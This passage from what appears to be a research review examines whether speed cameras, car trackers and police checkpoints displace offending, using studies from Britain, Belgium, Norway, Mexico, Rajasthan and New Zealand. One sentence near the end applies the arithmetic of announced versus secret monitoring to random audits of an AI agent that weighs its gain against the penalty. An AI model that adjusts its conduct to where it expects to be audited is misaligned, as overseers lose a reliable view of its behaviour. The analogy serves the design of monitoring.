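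The types differed in what they seemed to gain from speeding and what they feared. Manipulators were the youngest and had driven fastest before the cameras arrived. They thought they knew where the cameras were and how to pass them without being caught. Defiers also liked to drive fast, but they were the least likely to expect the police to act on a photograph. Deterred drivers resembled conformers in many ways but were more likely to have penalty points on their licences. In interviews, they gave fear of more points as one of their main reasons for slowing down. This fits the economic model, since a driver close to losing his licence has more to lose from another offence.

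Average speed can follow the V-shaped profile even if most drivers don't brake at all. For example, it would dip by 6 km/h if three drivers in ten each slowed down by 20 km/h and the rest kept their speed.

Manipulators are the drivers most likely to displace their speeding, but the survey question that identified them covered only where they drove fast, not whether they now drove faster between cameras than they used to. At least one of the 105 people Corbett and Simon interviewed described displacement. He had generally slowed down on the road with cameras, but he still sped up between them and drove well over the limit elsewhere to make up for lost time. Most of the survey evidence is against displacement, and the researchers concluded that drivers also slowed down on roads without camera signs.

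That conclusion relies on drivers' own reports. In the six surveys that allowed a comparison, between 80 and 98% of drivers observed at 38 mph or more reported a lower usual speed. A single observation may not reflect a driver's usual speed, but a gap this consistent suggests that many fast drivers understated theirs. The surveys are therefore least reliable for the people most likely to speed up after a camera.

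### Why most drivers have little reason to compensate

The evidence fits localized compliance much better than displacement. Drivers slow down sharply at the camera and are usually back near their old speed within a kilometre. Some of the benefit diffuses over the first few hundred metres, and sometimes further. A few drivers probably compensate, but no study reviewed here shows convincingly that they cancel out a substantial part of the reduction.

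The economic model helps to explain why drivers differ from burglars in this respect. A burglar kept off one street still needs money, but a driver who slows down for a camera loses only a little time. Someone who usually drives at 100 km/h but slows to 88 for 500 metres loses about two and a half seconds, which he could recover by driving at 108 for the next 900 metres or so. But if he thought the time saved was worth the extra risk, he would probably have been driving at 108 there already. The camera gives him a new reason to speed up only if those seconds matter to him, for instance because he is late and has already slowed down for several other cameras.

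A fixed camera leaves most of the road beyond it unchanged, so its benefit depends heavily on where the authorities put it. It can prevent many crashes if they cluster within a few hundred metres, but far fewer if they are spread over a long stretch of road.

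## What changes when speed is measured over a whole stretch

A driver can pass a fixed camera without penalty by slowing down for a few hundred metres. Average-speed cameras, also called section control or point-to-point enforcement, time each vehicle between two points, so the driver's speed over the whole stretch affects the result. *The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain* (Owen, Ursachi and Allsop, 2016) describes how they work. A camera at the entry reads the number plate and records the time, and another does the same at the exit. The system divides the distance by the time between the two readings to get the average speed. If that speed is above a set threshold, the system records an offence, which police staff may review before they contact the vehicle's registered keeper.

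The shortest measured section in Britain is 390 metres long and the longest is 46 km. Authorities can link several pairs of cameras to cover a longer road, as they have on 159 km of the A9 in Scotland, according to the RAC Foundation's *Effectiveness of average speed cameras in Great Britain* (2016). Early systems spread slowly because they cost up to £1.5 million a mile, but by 2016 the price had fallen to about £100,000 a mile.

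### Ten kilometres with a limit of 100 km/h

At exactly 100 km/h, 10 km takes 360 seconds. Anyone who arrives sooner has averaged more than the limit.

| How the driver covers the 10 km | Time | Average speed | Over the average limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h throughout | 300 s | 120 km/h | Yes |
| 120 km/h, but 100 for 1 km around a fixed camera | 306 s | 118 km/h | Yes |
| 5 km at 120 km/h, then 5 km at 86 | 360 s | 100 km/h | No |
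| 100 km/h throughout | 360 s | 100 km/h | No |

The driver in the second row gets past a fixed camera and gives up only six of the 60 seconds he gains by speeding. Average-speed cameras would catch him. To avoid that after driving 5 km at 120 km/h, which takes 150 seconds, he has to take 210 seconds over the other 5 km, at about 86 km/h. He then arrives when he would have at a steady 100. The longer he waits before slowing down, the slower he has to go. After 9 km at 120, he has to take 90 seconds over the last kilometre, which means driving at 40 km/h.

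On a stretch of length L with a speed limit of V, a driver complies only if his total time T is at least L/V, however he varies his speed along the way. Most drivers who speed hope to save time. A driver can slow down at a fixed camera and lose almost no time, but average-speed cameras penalize the time saved over the whole stretch. In the economic model, speeding within the stretch no longer brings any gain unless the driver is willing to risk the fine.

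This doesn't apply to drivers who enjoy speed for its own sake. They can still drive at 120 for half the stretch if they are willing to drive the other half slowly enough to keep their average within the limit.

### What the average leaves out

The risk of a crash depends on how fast a vehicle is going at a particular place. Suppose the fast 5 km in the third row include a sharp bend. The driver takes the bend at 120, slows to 86 on a safe straight road, and passes the second camera with a legal average. A fixed camera at the bend would have caught him. If most of the danger on a road comes from one bend, measuring speed over the whole stretch may therefore be a worse choice than putting a fixed camera there.

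The system also misses vehicles that don't pass both cameras. The Brussels Times' *Flemish government to replace speed cameras with average speed zones* reports that the Flemish roads agency considers the number of junctions before choosing a site, because drivers who join after the first camera could speed without being caught. Owen and colleagues likewise note that sites should have few entry and exit points.

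The average also doesn't cover the road beyond the exit, where drivers have more lost time to make up than after a fixed camera. The driver in the example lost six seconds to the fixed camera but loses a minute to the average-speed cameras. If he drives at 140 instead of his usual 120 after the exit, he needs 14 km to recover the minute, compared with 1.4 km for the six seconds. So if cameras displace speeding, average-speed cameras should displace more of it to the road beyond them.

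Drivers can also take another road. If the main road takes five minutes and a parallel route takes five and a half, the main road is faster. But if the cameras make drivers slow down so that the main road takes six minutes, the parallel route becomes faster.

### Speeds on and around a Flemish motorway section

De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2014), in *Automated section speed control on motorways*, tested whether section control on the E40 in Belgium had effects beyond the exit. The authorities installed it in both directions in March 2013, over 7.4 km with a limit of 120 km/h. The researchers compared speeds during a week in March 2012 with speeds during a week in April 2013, and adjusted for the trend at two points on the same motorway 35 km away. On the enforced sections, average speed fell by 5.8 km/h in freely moving traffic, and the odds of speeding fell by 74%.

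Speeding also became much less common outside the sections. De Pauw gives the results for each measuring point, here with all traffic included.

| Direction | Measuring point | Change in the odds of speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 2.4 km before the section | −40% |
| | 1.7 km before | −42% |
| | On the section | −70% |
| | 0.6 km after | −47% |
| | 6.4 km after | −47% |
| Ghent | 6.4 km before the section | −55% |
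| | 0.6 km before | −70% |
| | On the section | −77% |
| | 2.3 km after | −58% |

This is diffusion of benefits, and drivers showed no sign of making up for lost time. By contrast, average speeds around the fixed cameras the same team studied had hardly changed except at the camera itself.

The effect may have reached so widely because many drivers didn't know where the section began and ended, as the cameras are on bridges, where drivers can't see them clearly. Equipment for weighing moving lorries also stood about 3 km before the entrance in the Ghent direction, and some drivers may have mistaken it for the cameras. It was already there in 2012, but drivers had no speed-related reason to notice it then. De Pauw also measured speeds only a month after enforcement began, while drivers in the fixed-camera study had had much longer to learn where they could speed without being caught.

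Speeds also became more uniform on the enforced sections. In the Ghent direction, their standard deviation fell from 13.3 to 9.1 km/h, but hardly changed at the comparison points. This matters because De Pauw attributes some of the extra crashes around fixed cameras to sudden braking.

De Pauw had only one measuring point on each E40 section, so the results can't show whether drivers sped up between the cameras. There is some evidence from a 1.9 km section of the E17 with a limit of 90 km/h, where 22.2% of cars were speeding at the entrance, 11.4% in the middle and 7.4% shortly before the exit. Some drivers may have entered too fast and then slowed down to lower their average. But in a Norwegian study by Ragnøy, which De Pauw cites, speeds fell more at the entrance and exit than in the middle. That suggests some drivers braked for the cameras as if they were two fixed ones, although they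 gained nothing by doing so.

### Crashes on the enforced stretch

The most quoted figures come from Høye's 2014 meta-analysis of fixed and average-speed cameras. With average-speed cameras, crashes fell by 30%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 56%. Høye found no sign that regression to the mean or publication bias had affected these results, but they rest on only five estimates from four studies. With so few estimates, one unusual road can change the average a good deal, and tests for bias can't detect much.

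*Evaluation of the crash effects of section control* (Høye, 2014) is a separate study of 14 Norwegian sites that used the empirical Bayes method to correct for regression to the mean. This method estimates how many crashes a site would have had without the cameras by combining the site's own record with the normal number for similar roads. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by a statistically significant 49%. Injury crashes fell by 12%, which was not significant, and Høye calculated that detecting a fall of that size as significant would have required at least five times as many sites.

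These were unusual roads. Eight of the 14 sites were in tunnels, seven of them under the sea, and most of the tunnel sites were on steep descents. A single crash can also heavily affect the number of victims. One crash in the period before the cameras killed five people, so Høye recalculated the results with that site's count set to one.

The Norwegian evaluation also covered the 3 km of road after the exit, where injury crashes fell by a statistically significant 46%. Høye concluded that few drivers were likely to be speeding up there to compensate. That seems right, since compensation should have increased crashes. But the size of the fall is doubtful, because it is nearly four times the estimated fall between the cameras, and there is no obvious reason why enforcement would work better where it has ended. Chance probably made the estimate for the road after the exit too high, the estimate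 for the road between the cameras too low, or both.

Owen and colleagues analysed more road, a total of 294 km across 25 of the 51 permanent British sites they identified. They left out sites that had already had speed cameras or where the speed limit had changed, and they used 13,160 km of similar roads in the same areas to adjust for the general trend. Fatal and serious collisions fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 25 to 46%), and all injury collisions fell by 16% (9 to 22%).

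Their study also shows how much site selection can matter. During the years that authorities had used to justify the cameras, the sites had 25% more fatal and serious collisions than in the other years before installation. A site that returns to normal after such a period will show a 20% fall even if the cameras have no effect. Owen and colleagues excluded those years from the "before" period, but they had to estimate which years to exclude for 11 of the 25 sites, so some regression to the mean may remain. A plain before-and-after count, at a smaller set of sites, gave a fall of 50%. They also checked a few sites that authorities had considered for average-speed cameras but never equipped. Collisions there fell by only 3% compared with similar roads, which could easily be chance.

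Two evaluations of the E40 in Belgium also found fewer crashes. De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues (2015), in *Effecten van onbemande snelheidshandhaving op autosnelwegen in Vlaanderen*, reported 31% fewer injury crashes and 18% fewer crashes with only material damage, but they had just nine months of data after installation and advised caution. *The Impact of Trajectory Speed Control* (2014), by the Belgian transport consultancy TML, found about 15% fewer accidents. On South Korean expressways, Shim, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Section Speed Enforcement System Using Empirical Bayes Approach*, found a 43% reduction that began immediately.

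The effect may not last without continued enforcement. In *Effects on speed and safety of point-to-point speed enforcement systems*, Montella, Imbriani and colleagues found that speeding on an urban motorway in Naples increased again over time and the reduction in crashes shrank. They recommend constant monitoring and appropriate penalties. Even if the cameras measure average speed accurately, a driver who learns that fines rarely follow has no reason to keep that average under the limit.

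### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers at Hasselt University found that accidents on ordinary municipal roads in the Belgian province of Limburg fell by 38% where there were average-speed checks, compared with similar roads without them, according to newmobility.news' *Average speed checks in Limburg reduce accidents by 38%* (2025). The data covered 2018 to 2023, according to Gemeente Rotselaar's *Motivering automatische snelheidshandhaving* (2026), in which the Flemish municipality argues for more such checks. The comparison with similar roads accounts for the general trend in accidents but not for any regression to the mean.

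From 2010, New South Wales, Australia, used average-speed cameras to fine drivers of heavy vehicles but not car drivers. The NSW Government's *Safety switch* reports that deaths and serious injuries from heavy-vehicle crashes at the camera sites were about 50% lower in the five years after installation than in the five years before. This comparison doesn't account for trends or for how the sites were chosen. *NSW average speed camera trial*, published by the motoring organization NRMA, reports that about 80% of the fatal and serious crashes on these sections of road did not involve a truck.

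In 2025 the state began a trial that extended enforcement to light vehicles at two sites, 15 and 16 km long. For the first two months, most speeding drivers received only a warning letter, and fines began on 1 July. NSW Government's *Nothing average about speed reduction camera trial as speeding rates nearly halved* reports that between May and July the share of light vehicles caught speeding fell from one in 146 to one in 317 at one site and from one in 138 to one in 214 at the other. The cameras had been there for years, so the new element was the penalty. Drivers were already receiving warnings in May, so these figures may understate the full effect, but without a comparison road they can't separate the effect of the trial from that of other changes.

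A year later, Transport for NSW claimed a 76% improvement in compliance. Since over 99% of the drivers checked in May 2025 were already complying, this presumably means a fall in offences. The agency extended the trial and expected an independent review in October 2026. Late that month, Edwards (2026) reported in *Regional roads, e-bikes and speed cameras targeted in plan* that the state would consider using average-speed cameras more widely for light vehicles.

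### Whether they work better than fixed cameras

*How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, compares two meta-analyses. In one, fixed and other speed cameras reduced all crashes by 19% and serious and fatal crashes by 21%. In the other, by Høye, average-speed checks reduced them by 30% and 56%. SWOV concludes that average-speed checks are more effective.

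The conclusion may well be right, but these percentages support it only weakly. They come from different roads, and a descent into an undersea tunnel, where vehicles tend to gain speed all the way down, suits average-speed enforcement unusually well. Eight of the 14 Norwegian sites previously had fixed cameras, but Høye adjusted for their assumed effect, so the results show the benefit over having no camera rather than over a fixed one. Authorities may also have chosen the two kinds of site for different reasons, in which case regression to the mean would affect the two sets of results to different degrees.

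A fairer test is to replace one kind of camera with the other on the same road. Lahrmann, Brassøe and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Impact of Average Speed Control in the UK*, studied six British sites where average-speed cameras replaced point-based ones, and concluded that average-speed control improves safety more. According to CMF Clearinghouse's *Install automated section speed enforcement system* (2018), an entry in an American database of road-safety results, the sites covered 8.7 miles of road around Cambridge and Huntingdon. They had 43 fatal and serious crashes before the change and 16 after it, with three years of data per site for each period. The database lists this as a 70% reduction, although the raw counts fell by 63%.

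A fall from 43 to 16 is too large to be chance alone, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison, made while injury collisions were falling across Britain. If that trend had reduced serious crashes by 20%, for example, the sites would have had about 34 without the new cameras, and the remaining fall, from 34 to 16, would be 53%.

There is another reason to doubt that the cameras caused the whole fall. CMF Clearinghouse lists a reduction of only 24% at the study's sites with no earlier cameras. If fixed cameras prevent any crashes, replacing them with average-speed cameras should reduce crashes by less than installing average-speed cameras on a road without any. The figures for the two groups of sites may cover crashes of different severity, and the roads may have differed, but it would be unwise to treat 63% or 70% as the typical gain from switching.

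Percentages also don't show how much road each system covers. Suppose a 10 km road has 20 crashes a year, spread evenly. A fixed camera that prevents 20% of crashes over 1 km prevents 0.4 crashes a year, while average-speed cameras that prevent 30% over the whole 10 km prevent six. If half of the crashes happen in one kilometre, a fixed camera there prevents two. The average-speed cameras therefore prevent 15 times as many crashes as the fixed camera in the first case and three times as many in the second, although the two percentages are fairly similar.

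The Flemish speed data are the best evidence for the advantage of average-speed cameras, because the same researchers used the same method to study both systems on similar motorways. Both slowed drivers by about 6 km/h at the enforced points the researchers measured. But the fixed cameras did so only at one spot, whereas the average-speed cameras enforced the limit over 7.4 km.

### Beyond the exit and on other roads

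Neither the Flemish speeds nor the Norwegian crashes show displacement beyond the exit, which might be expected if drivers tried to make up the lost minute. In Naples, Montella and colleagues also found 21% fewer crashes on the part of the motorway where the system was not active. But on straight stretches there, the reduction was 8.7% with a standard error of 9 points, according to CMF Clearinghouse, so it could be due to chance. The study by Owen and colleagues adds little evidence on displacement, because its sites ended 15 seconds' drive beyond the last camera, or about 400 metres at 60 mph.

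Part of the explanation may be that drivers actually lose less than a minute. On the E40, a driver who used to travel at 130 km/h loses 17 seconds over the 7.4 km. Many drivers lose no time because they were already within the limit.

Evidence about other roads is much more limited. None of the evaluations of average-speed cameras described here reports how traffic changed on parallel routes. The British study used similar roads in the same areas for comparison, so some diverted traffic may have moved onto them. There were about 45 km of comparison road for every kilometre under enforcement, so a few extra crashes there would have barely affected the results and would have gone unnoticed.

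Diversion is unlikely at many of the sites studied. Leaving a motorway to save 17 seconds makes no sense, and a driver heading for an undersea tunnel usually has no quick alternative. Diversion is more plausible on municipal roads. On a 2 km road with a limit of 50 km/h, someone who used to drive at 60 loses 24 seconds by keeping to the limit, and a parallel residential street may take only slightly longer than the main road used to. If drivers in Limburg switched to roads that the Hasselt researchers used for comparison, the 38% figure overstates the benefit.

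Rotselaar intends to use the police time freed up by the cameras for mobile speed checks elsewhere, including in residential areas. These checks would make such detours less attractive. The municipality also plans to count traffic again after installing new cameras, but the counts will reveal diversion only if they also cover the surrounding streets.

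## Whether it matters that offenders know what is monitored

Unlike Rotselaar's cameras, its mobile speed checks would be in places drivers couldn't learn in advance. Monitoring should displace harm only if offenders can tell, or think they can tell, which places are unmonitored. Otherwise moving doesn't lower their risk, and they can only carry on or stop.

Displacement is possible when offenders know what is monitored, but this knowledge doesn't guarantee it. Regular drivers know where the fixed cameras are, and most return to their usual speed after passing them. A good test of whether this knowledge matters would compare hidden and known versions of the same kind of monitoring.

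### One tracking device in two countries

Lojack is a radio transmitter the size of a pack of cards, hidden inside a car. It stays silent until the owner reports a theft, when it is switched on remotely so that the police can follow its signal.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack's effect in the United States, where cars carry no outward sign of the transmitter. Thieves are as likely to steal a car with Lojack as one without it, so any theft it deters benefits all car owners in the area. They found that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state, while other crimes hardly changed. NBER's summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), puts the effect in central cities at one fewer theft a year for every three devices.

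A few transmitters can be effective because professional thieves steal many cars. If 2% of cars have Lojack, someone who steals one car has a 2% chance of picking one with it. Someone who steals 50 has a 64% chance of picking at least one, and he can't reduce that chance by choosing his cars more carefully.

However, uncertainty may not explain the whole fall in theft. The arrest rate was three times higher for stolen cars with Lojack than for those without it, and in Los Angeles the device led to the break-up of 53 "chop shops", where stolen cars are dismantled for parts. Jailing thieves and closing the shops that buy from them would reduce theft even if thieves did not know about Lojack.

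In Mexico, thieves did know which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2013) describes an exclusive deal under which Ford installed Lojack in certain new models, starting with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001. By 2003 the programme covered nine models in four states, and Ford's dealers advertised it heavily in the local media. The transmitter was still hidden, but the new models that had it were easy to recognize.

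Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to estimate how the programme changed the number of cars stolen each year.

| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojack models in covered states | 247 | −119 | 2 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | 5 |
| Other models in covered states | 3,873 | −298 | 236 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | 49 |

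Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52%, which offset 18% of the reduction. The rise was largest in states within about 320 km, where the risk of theft for these models went up by 156%. States further away showed no statistically significant change. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the pattern to the market for stolen parts. A thief with a buyer for Windstar parts needs a Windstar, so a Windstar in the next state is a better substitute than a different car on the same street.

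The 18% figure covers only theft that moved to the same models. The estimates for other models are too imprecise to show whether theft moved there too. In states without Lojack, for example, the data are compatible with a change of between about 54 fewer thefts of other models a year and 138 more, and an increase of 138 would cancel the whole gain. As in the policing experiments, a shift spread over many targets is hard to detect.

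The Mexican programme also contained a small test of hidden protection. Ford paid for the recovery service for one year, then owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep it. Only 60% did, and thieves couldn't tell which cars still had the service. If deterrence were proportional to coverage, the reduction in theft should have shrunk from 51% in a car's first year to about 31% in its second. The estimate for the second year was 44%, which suggests that thieves' uncertainty protected the owners who hadn't renewed, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 31%.

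The contrast between the two countries fits the claim that displacement depends on what offenders know, but the countries also differed in many other ways. More than half of vehicle thefts in Mexico take place at gunpoint, for instance, so the thieves there may have been a different sort of criminal. American thieves also couldn't tell which cars had Lojack, but they could find out which cities had it and steal elsewhere.

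### Checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan

An experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan is a cleaner test because it randomly varied how predictable enforcement was. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, worked with the state police on a crackdown on drunk driving. The police had rarely checked drivers for alcohol before. Surveyors visited areas outside the programme on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven.

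In the main round, in 2011, 123 of 183 police stations set up checkpoints and the rest served as a comparison, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. The researchers also used data from a pilot at 40 stations the year before. Each police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, as far as possible on the same day each week. Others rotated among the three in random order. The researchers also randomly assigned stations to hold one, two or three checkpoints a week, always between 7 and 10 p.m.

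Across all stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints, but its results section gives them for fixed and rotating checkpoints combined. With rotating checkpoints alone, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the fall in deaths was significant only at the 10% level. An earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) put these two reductions at 29% and 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect in either version.

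This was apparently because drivers had learned to avoid checkpoints that stayed in one place. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night where they held checkpoints more often, and the number fell as the weeks went by. At rotating checkpoints, the number held steady.

But rotation both made the checkpoints harder to predict and put some enforcement on all three of the best roads instead of one. Duflo and colleagues partly separated these two changes by comparing stations that held one fixed checkpoint a week on the main road with stations that rotated three a week among the roads, so both groups checked the main road about once a week. As checks accumulated, the number of drunk drivers caught on that road fell at the fixed stations but not at the rotating ones. This shows that drivers avoided the main road only when they had somewhere better to go. It doesn't show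 whether a fixed, well-known checkpoint on each of the three roads would have worked as well as rotation.

After the crackdown, the police held one last round of checkpoints, all at the second-best place. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in areas where checkpoints had rotated than in the comparison areas. In areas with fixed checkpoints, they caught 32% fewer, even though they had never checked anyone on that road. So even checkpoints at a known location produced some diffusion of benefits. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met the police on the main road assumed that the next most obvious road was risky too. The estimated effect lasted 39 days. Only 60% of stations carried out this last check, but the researchers found no sign that this distorted the comparison.

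Rotating the checkpoints made their locations harder to predict, but drivers could still learn the hours, since every checkpoint closed at 10 p.m. J-PAL reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% in areas with rotating checkpoints, probably because some people started drinking earlier. In areas with fixed checkpoints, drinkers could keep to their usual hours and take another road. The increase is not statistically significant in the 2024 version, so it is only a hint that the harm moved to a different time. It resembles what happened in Jersey City, where one man stayed out of sight on the days the narcotics officers came.

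### How drivers learn where the police are

Banerjee and colleagues explain these results with a model that economists and computer scientists call a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, doesn't know how often each pays out, and can find out only by playing. In Rajasthan the machines are roads. Each evening a driver who has been drinking, or means to, chooses one of three roads or stays at home. The value of a drunken trip on a particular road is

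u = d − π × λ × c

Here d is what the trip is worth to him if he meets no police, π is the probability he assigns to a crackdown being under way, λ is the probability he assigns to a checkpoint on that road that evening if there is a crackdown, and c is his loss from meeting a checkpoint. Staying at home is worth zero.

Experience changes λ. Suppose a driver's belief about a road is equivalent to having seen *a* evenings with a checkpoint and *b* evenings without one, so that λ = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Once he knows about the crackdown, each trip on which he meets a checkpoint adds one to *a*, and each trip without one adds one to *b*. If he stays at home, he learns nothing about any road.

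How fast a driver learns depends on how firm his initial belief was. On the second road, drivers initially put the chance of a checkpoint at 11.9%, with as much confidence as about eight evenings of experience would give them. Meeting one checkpoint there would raise their estimate to about 22%. On the main road they started at 14.5% but with almost no confidence, so a single encounter would convince them that the police were nearly always there.

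Clear trips also make a driver doubt that the crackdown is still going on. If he thinks that it has a chance η of ending each night, then after a trip on which he sees no police, π becomes

π′ = (1 − η) × π(1 − λ) / [π(1 − λ) + 1 − π]

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers initially put η at about 21%. The day after meeting a checkpoint, a driver therefore thinks there is a 79% chance that the crackdown continues. If he then takes a road where he expected a checkpoint every other evening and sees none, his estimate falls to 52%.

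Duflo and colleagues simulated how this affects individual drivers. One driver meets a checkpoint on the main road on night 23 of the crackdown. He avoids that road for seven weeks but still drives drunk on the other two. On night 74 he tries the main road again, finds no checkpoint, and gradually returns to his old habits. Another driver lives where the checkpoints rotate. She meets the police on the second road on night 20 and switches to the third, where she meets them again on night 39. She stays sober for about three weeks, then tries the second road again, meets another checkpoint, and stops driving drunk for the rest of the crackdown.

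The third road matters most for displacement, and the two versions of the model differ on it. In the 2019 estimates, drivers thought a checkpoint there was almost impossible, and drunk driving on it rose above its original level in areas with fixed checkpoints, which is displacement. In the 2024 estimates, drivers put the chance at 6%, and drunk driving on the third road first fell along with that on the other roads and then recovered, which looks more like localized compliance. Both results are model estimates based on accidents and arrests. The last round of checks, the most direct evidence on where drivers went, took place only on the second road. The experiment therefore shows that drivers learned to avoid fixed checkpoints, but not how many moved to other roads.

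The researchers also used the model to simulate other ways to spread 20 checkpoints over four months. With drivers' beliefs as they were, the best plan in the 2024 version used 100 days and put 12 of the 20 checkpoints away from the main road, which reduced simulated drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the campaign on the radio beforehand, without giving locations, raised the reduction to 72%.

If drivers already knew the police's habits from long experience, the best plan was quite different. The police would hold 90% of the checkpoints on the main road within 20 days, and drunk driving would fall by 97%. They would still need to hold the other 10% on the other roads, because drivers who knew those roads were never checked would move there at once. If every road has some chance of a checkpoint, drivers who know the odds but not the locations have no safe road to move to.

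These percentages are unreliable as forecasts. The 2019 version put the reduction from the best plan at 36%, not 67%. The model also treats meeting the police as so bad that a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would keep almost everyone at home, which is hard to reconcile with a typical fine of about $50.

### Speed cameras that drivers can't see

New Zealand police had used visible mobile speed cameras since late 1993, at signposted sites with a record of speed-related crashes. In mid-1997 they began hiding the cameras on 100 km/h roads in one of the country's four police regions, and publicized the change. *The relative effectiveness of a hidden versus a visible speed camera programme* (Keall, Povey and Frith, 2001) compared that region with the rest of the country over the first year. Visible cameras had reduced speeds and crashes mainly at the camera sites, whereas the hidden cameras reduced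 them more generally, on all 100 km/h roads.

During the trial and the month of publicity before it, average speeds fell by 3.2 km/h at the camera sites and by 1.6 km/h across all open roads, compared with the rest of the country. The fastest drivers slowed down even away from the sites, as the speed that only 15% of drivers exceeded fell by 3 km/h at the sites and by 4 km/h on open roads in general. Crashes fell by an estimated 11% and casualties by 19%.

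This is diffusion of benefits, as one would expect if drivers knew about the cameras but couldn't tell where they were. But the police also issued about four times as many speeding tickets as before. Hiding the cameras was bound to catch more people, so the extra tickets were part of the policy. Still, a region that quadrupled its tickets with visible cameras might have seen some of the same benefit, and we can't tell how much from one region.

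Marciano and colleagues compared visible and hidden speed cameras in a laboratory experiment that kept other conditions equal. They had 58 students drive the same 24 km route in a simulator on three different days. Half of the students saw ten yellow camera boxes along the road. The other half saw only warning signs at the start, although the simulator checked their speed at the same ten places. Where the limit was 50 km/h, the median speed was 82.8 km/h with visible cameras and 52.6 km/h with hidden ones. Where the limit was 90 km/h, the medians were 101.3 km/h and 84.6 km/h.

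The gap widened as the students gained experience. In the 50 km/h stretches, students who faced hidden cameras drove more slowly on the second and third days than on the first. In the 90 km/h stretches, those who faced visible cameras drove faster on the third day than on the first two, presumably because they had learned how fast they could drive between the camera boxes without being caught.

The design exaggerated the difference. To imitate the appeal of speeding, the researchers paid students a small bonus for exceeding the limit at ten points away from the cameras. Students who could see the cameras could collect every bonus and avoid every fine, while the others had to guess where the cameras were. Students could lose at most about $3 a session, and they faced no risk of a crash. The experiment also had no group without cameras, so it can't show whether visible cameras displaced speeding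 or left it where it would have been anyway.

### When it pays to announce

Hiding what is monitored doesn't always prevent more harm than revealing it. The economist Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) explains why, treating the location of speed traps and the content of school exams as the same problem. If a teacher reveals the exam questions, pupils learn only those answers, but keeping the questions secret may lead able pupils to study the whole subject while those who find learning hard give up.

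Suppose the police can patrol 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and every speeder they see gets a fine of 100. If they keep the locations secret, a driver who speeds has a one-in-ten chance of being fined on each mile, so the expected fine is 10 a mile. Someone who gains 5 a mile from speeding will slow down along the entire road, but someone who gains 20 won't slow down at all. If the police announce the locations, both drivers will slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90.

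The police can also reveal only part of their plan, by announcing that they will be somewhere on a particular 40-mile stretch without saying where. The chance of a fine there rises to one in four and the expected fine to 25, which is enough to deter both drivers.

| What the police reveal | Miles on which a driver who gains 5 slows down | Miles on which a driver who gains 20 slows down |
|---|---|---|
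| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| The exact 10 miles | 10 | 10 |
| A 40-mile stretch | 40 | 40 |

The best policy depends on the mix of drivers. If the two kinds drive equally far, complete secrecy prevents the most speeding when more than 40% of drivers gain only 5. Otherwise the 40-mile announcement does better. Announcing the exact 10 miles never reduces total speeding the most here, but it could be the best policy if those miles were by far the most dangerous. The same arithmetic applies to random audits of an AI agent, if the agent weighs its gain against the expected penalty.

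In this example, each driver decides about each mile separately, so speeding on one mile never makes him want to speed more on another. Announcing the monitored locations makes drivers comply there without displacing speeding to other miles. Secrecy can be useful even without displacement, because drivers then face a small risk of being caught anywhere on the road.

In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) apply this reasoning to crackdowns, short periods of intense policing between quieter ones. They show that concentrating enforcement in this way can be best for several goals the police might have, and they find support for the theory in Belgian police traffic data. According to a summary by the Barcelona School of Economics, the police publicize the date, time and place of such a crackdown in advance. The crackdown is random in that the police have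 no special reason to pick that day or road over another.

The 40-mile example shows why this can work. Patrols spread evenly are too thin to deter anyone who gains 20 from speeding. If the police concentrate them on 40 miles, they deter everyone there, and the police can choose a different stretch next week. But this works only if drivers who slow down on the day of the crackdown don't speed more the next day to make up for it. If they do, announcing the date helps them plan when to postpone their speeding.

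Evidence from the United States also suggests that visible enforcement can reduce harm. Matsuzawa (2025), in *The Deterrent Effect of Targeted and Salient Police Enforcement*, studied state bans on checkpoints for drivers under the influence of alcohol or drugs. In the first five years after a ban, deaths in crashes involving such drivers rose by 12.4%. Duflo and colleagues point out that many American police departments announce these checkpoints, sometimes down to the junction and the hour. If drivers had just gone around them, banning them would have caused few additional deaths.

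Rajasthan's fixed checkpoints seem to contradict this, but drivers there had little reason to expect checks on any other road. An American driver who hears about one checkpoint may reasonably assume the police are also out elsewhere that night. Publicity about a single location can therefore reduce offending across an area, as long as people don't assume it is the only place being monitored.

### Objections to secrecy

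Marciano and colleagues list critics' complaints that governments use speed cameras to raise money, and that the cameras are unreliable, invade privacy and are unfair. The complaint about fairness is that a camera can't stop a driver on the spot, so he can't explain himself as he could to a police officer. These complaints apply to visible cameras too, but the one about money is harder to answer when cameras are hidden. A visible camera has worked if it brings in no fines, while a hidden one that catches thousands of people a month has not yet slowed those people down.

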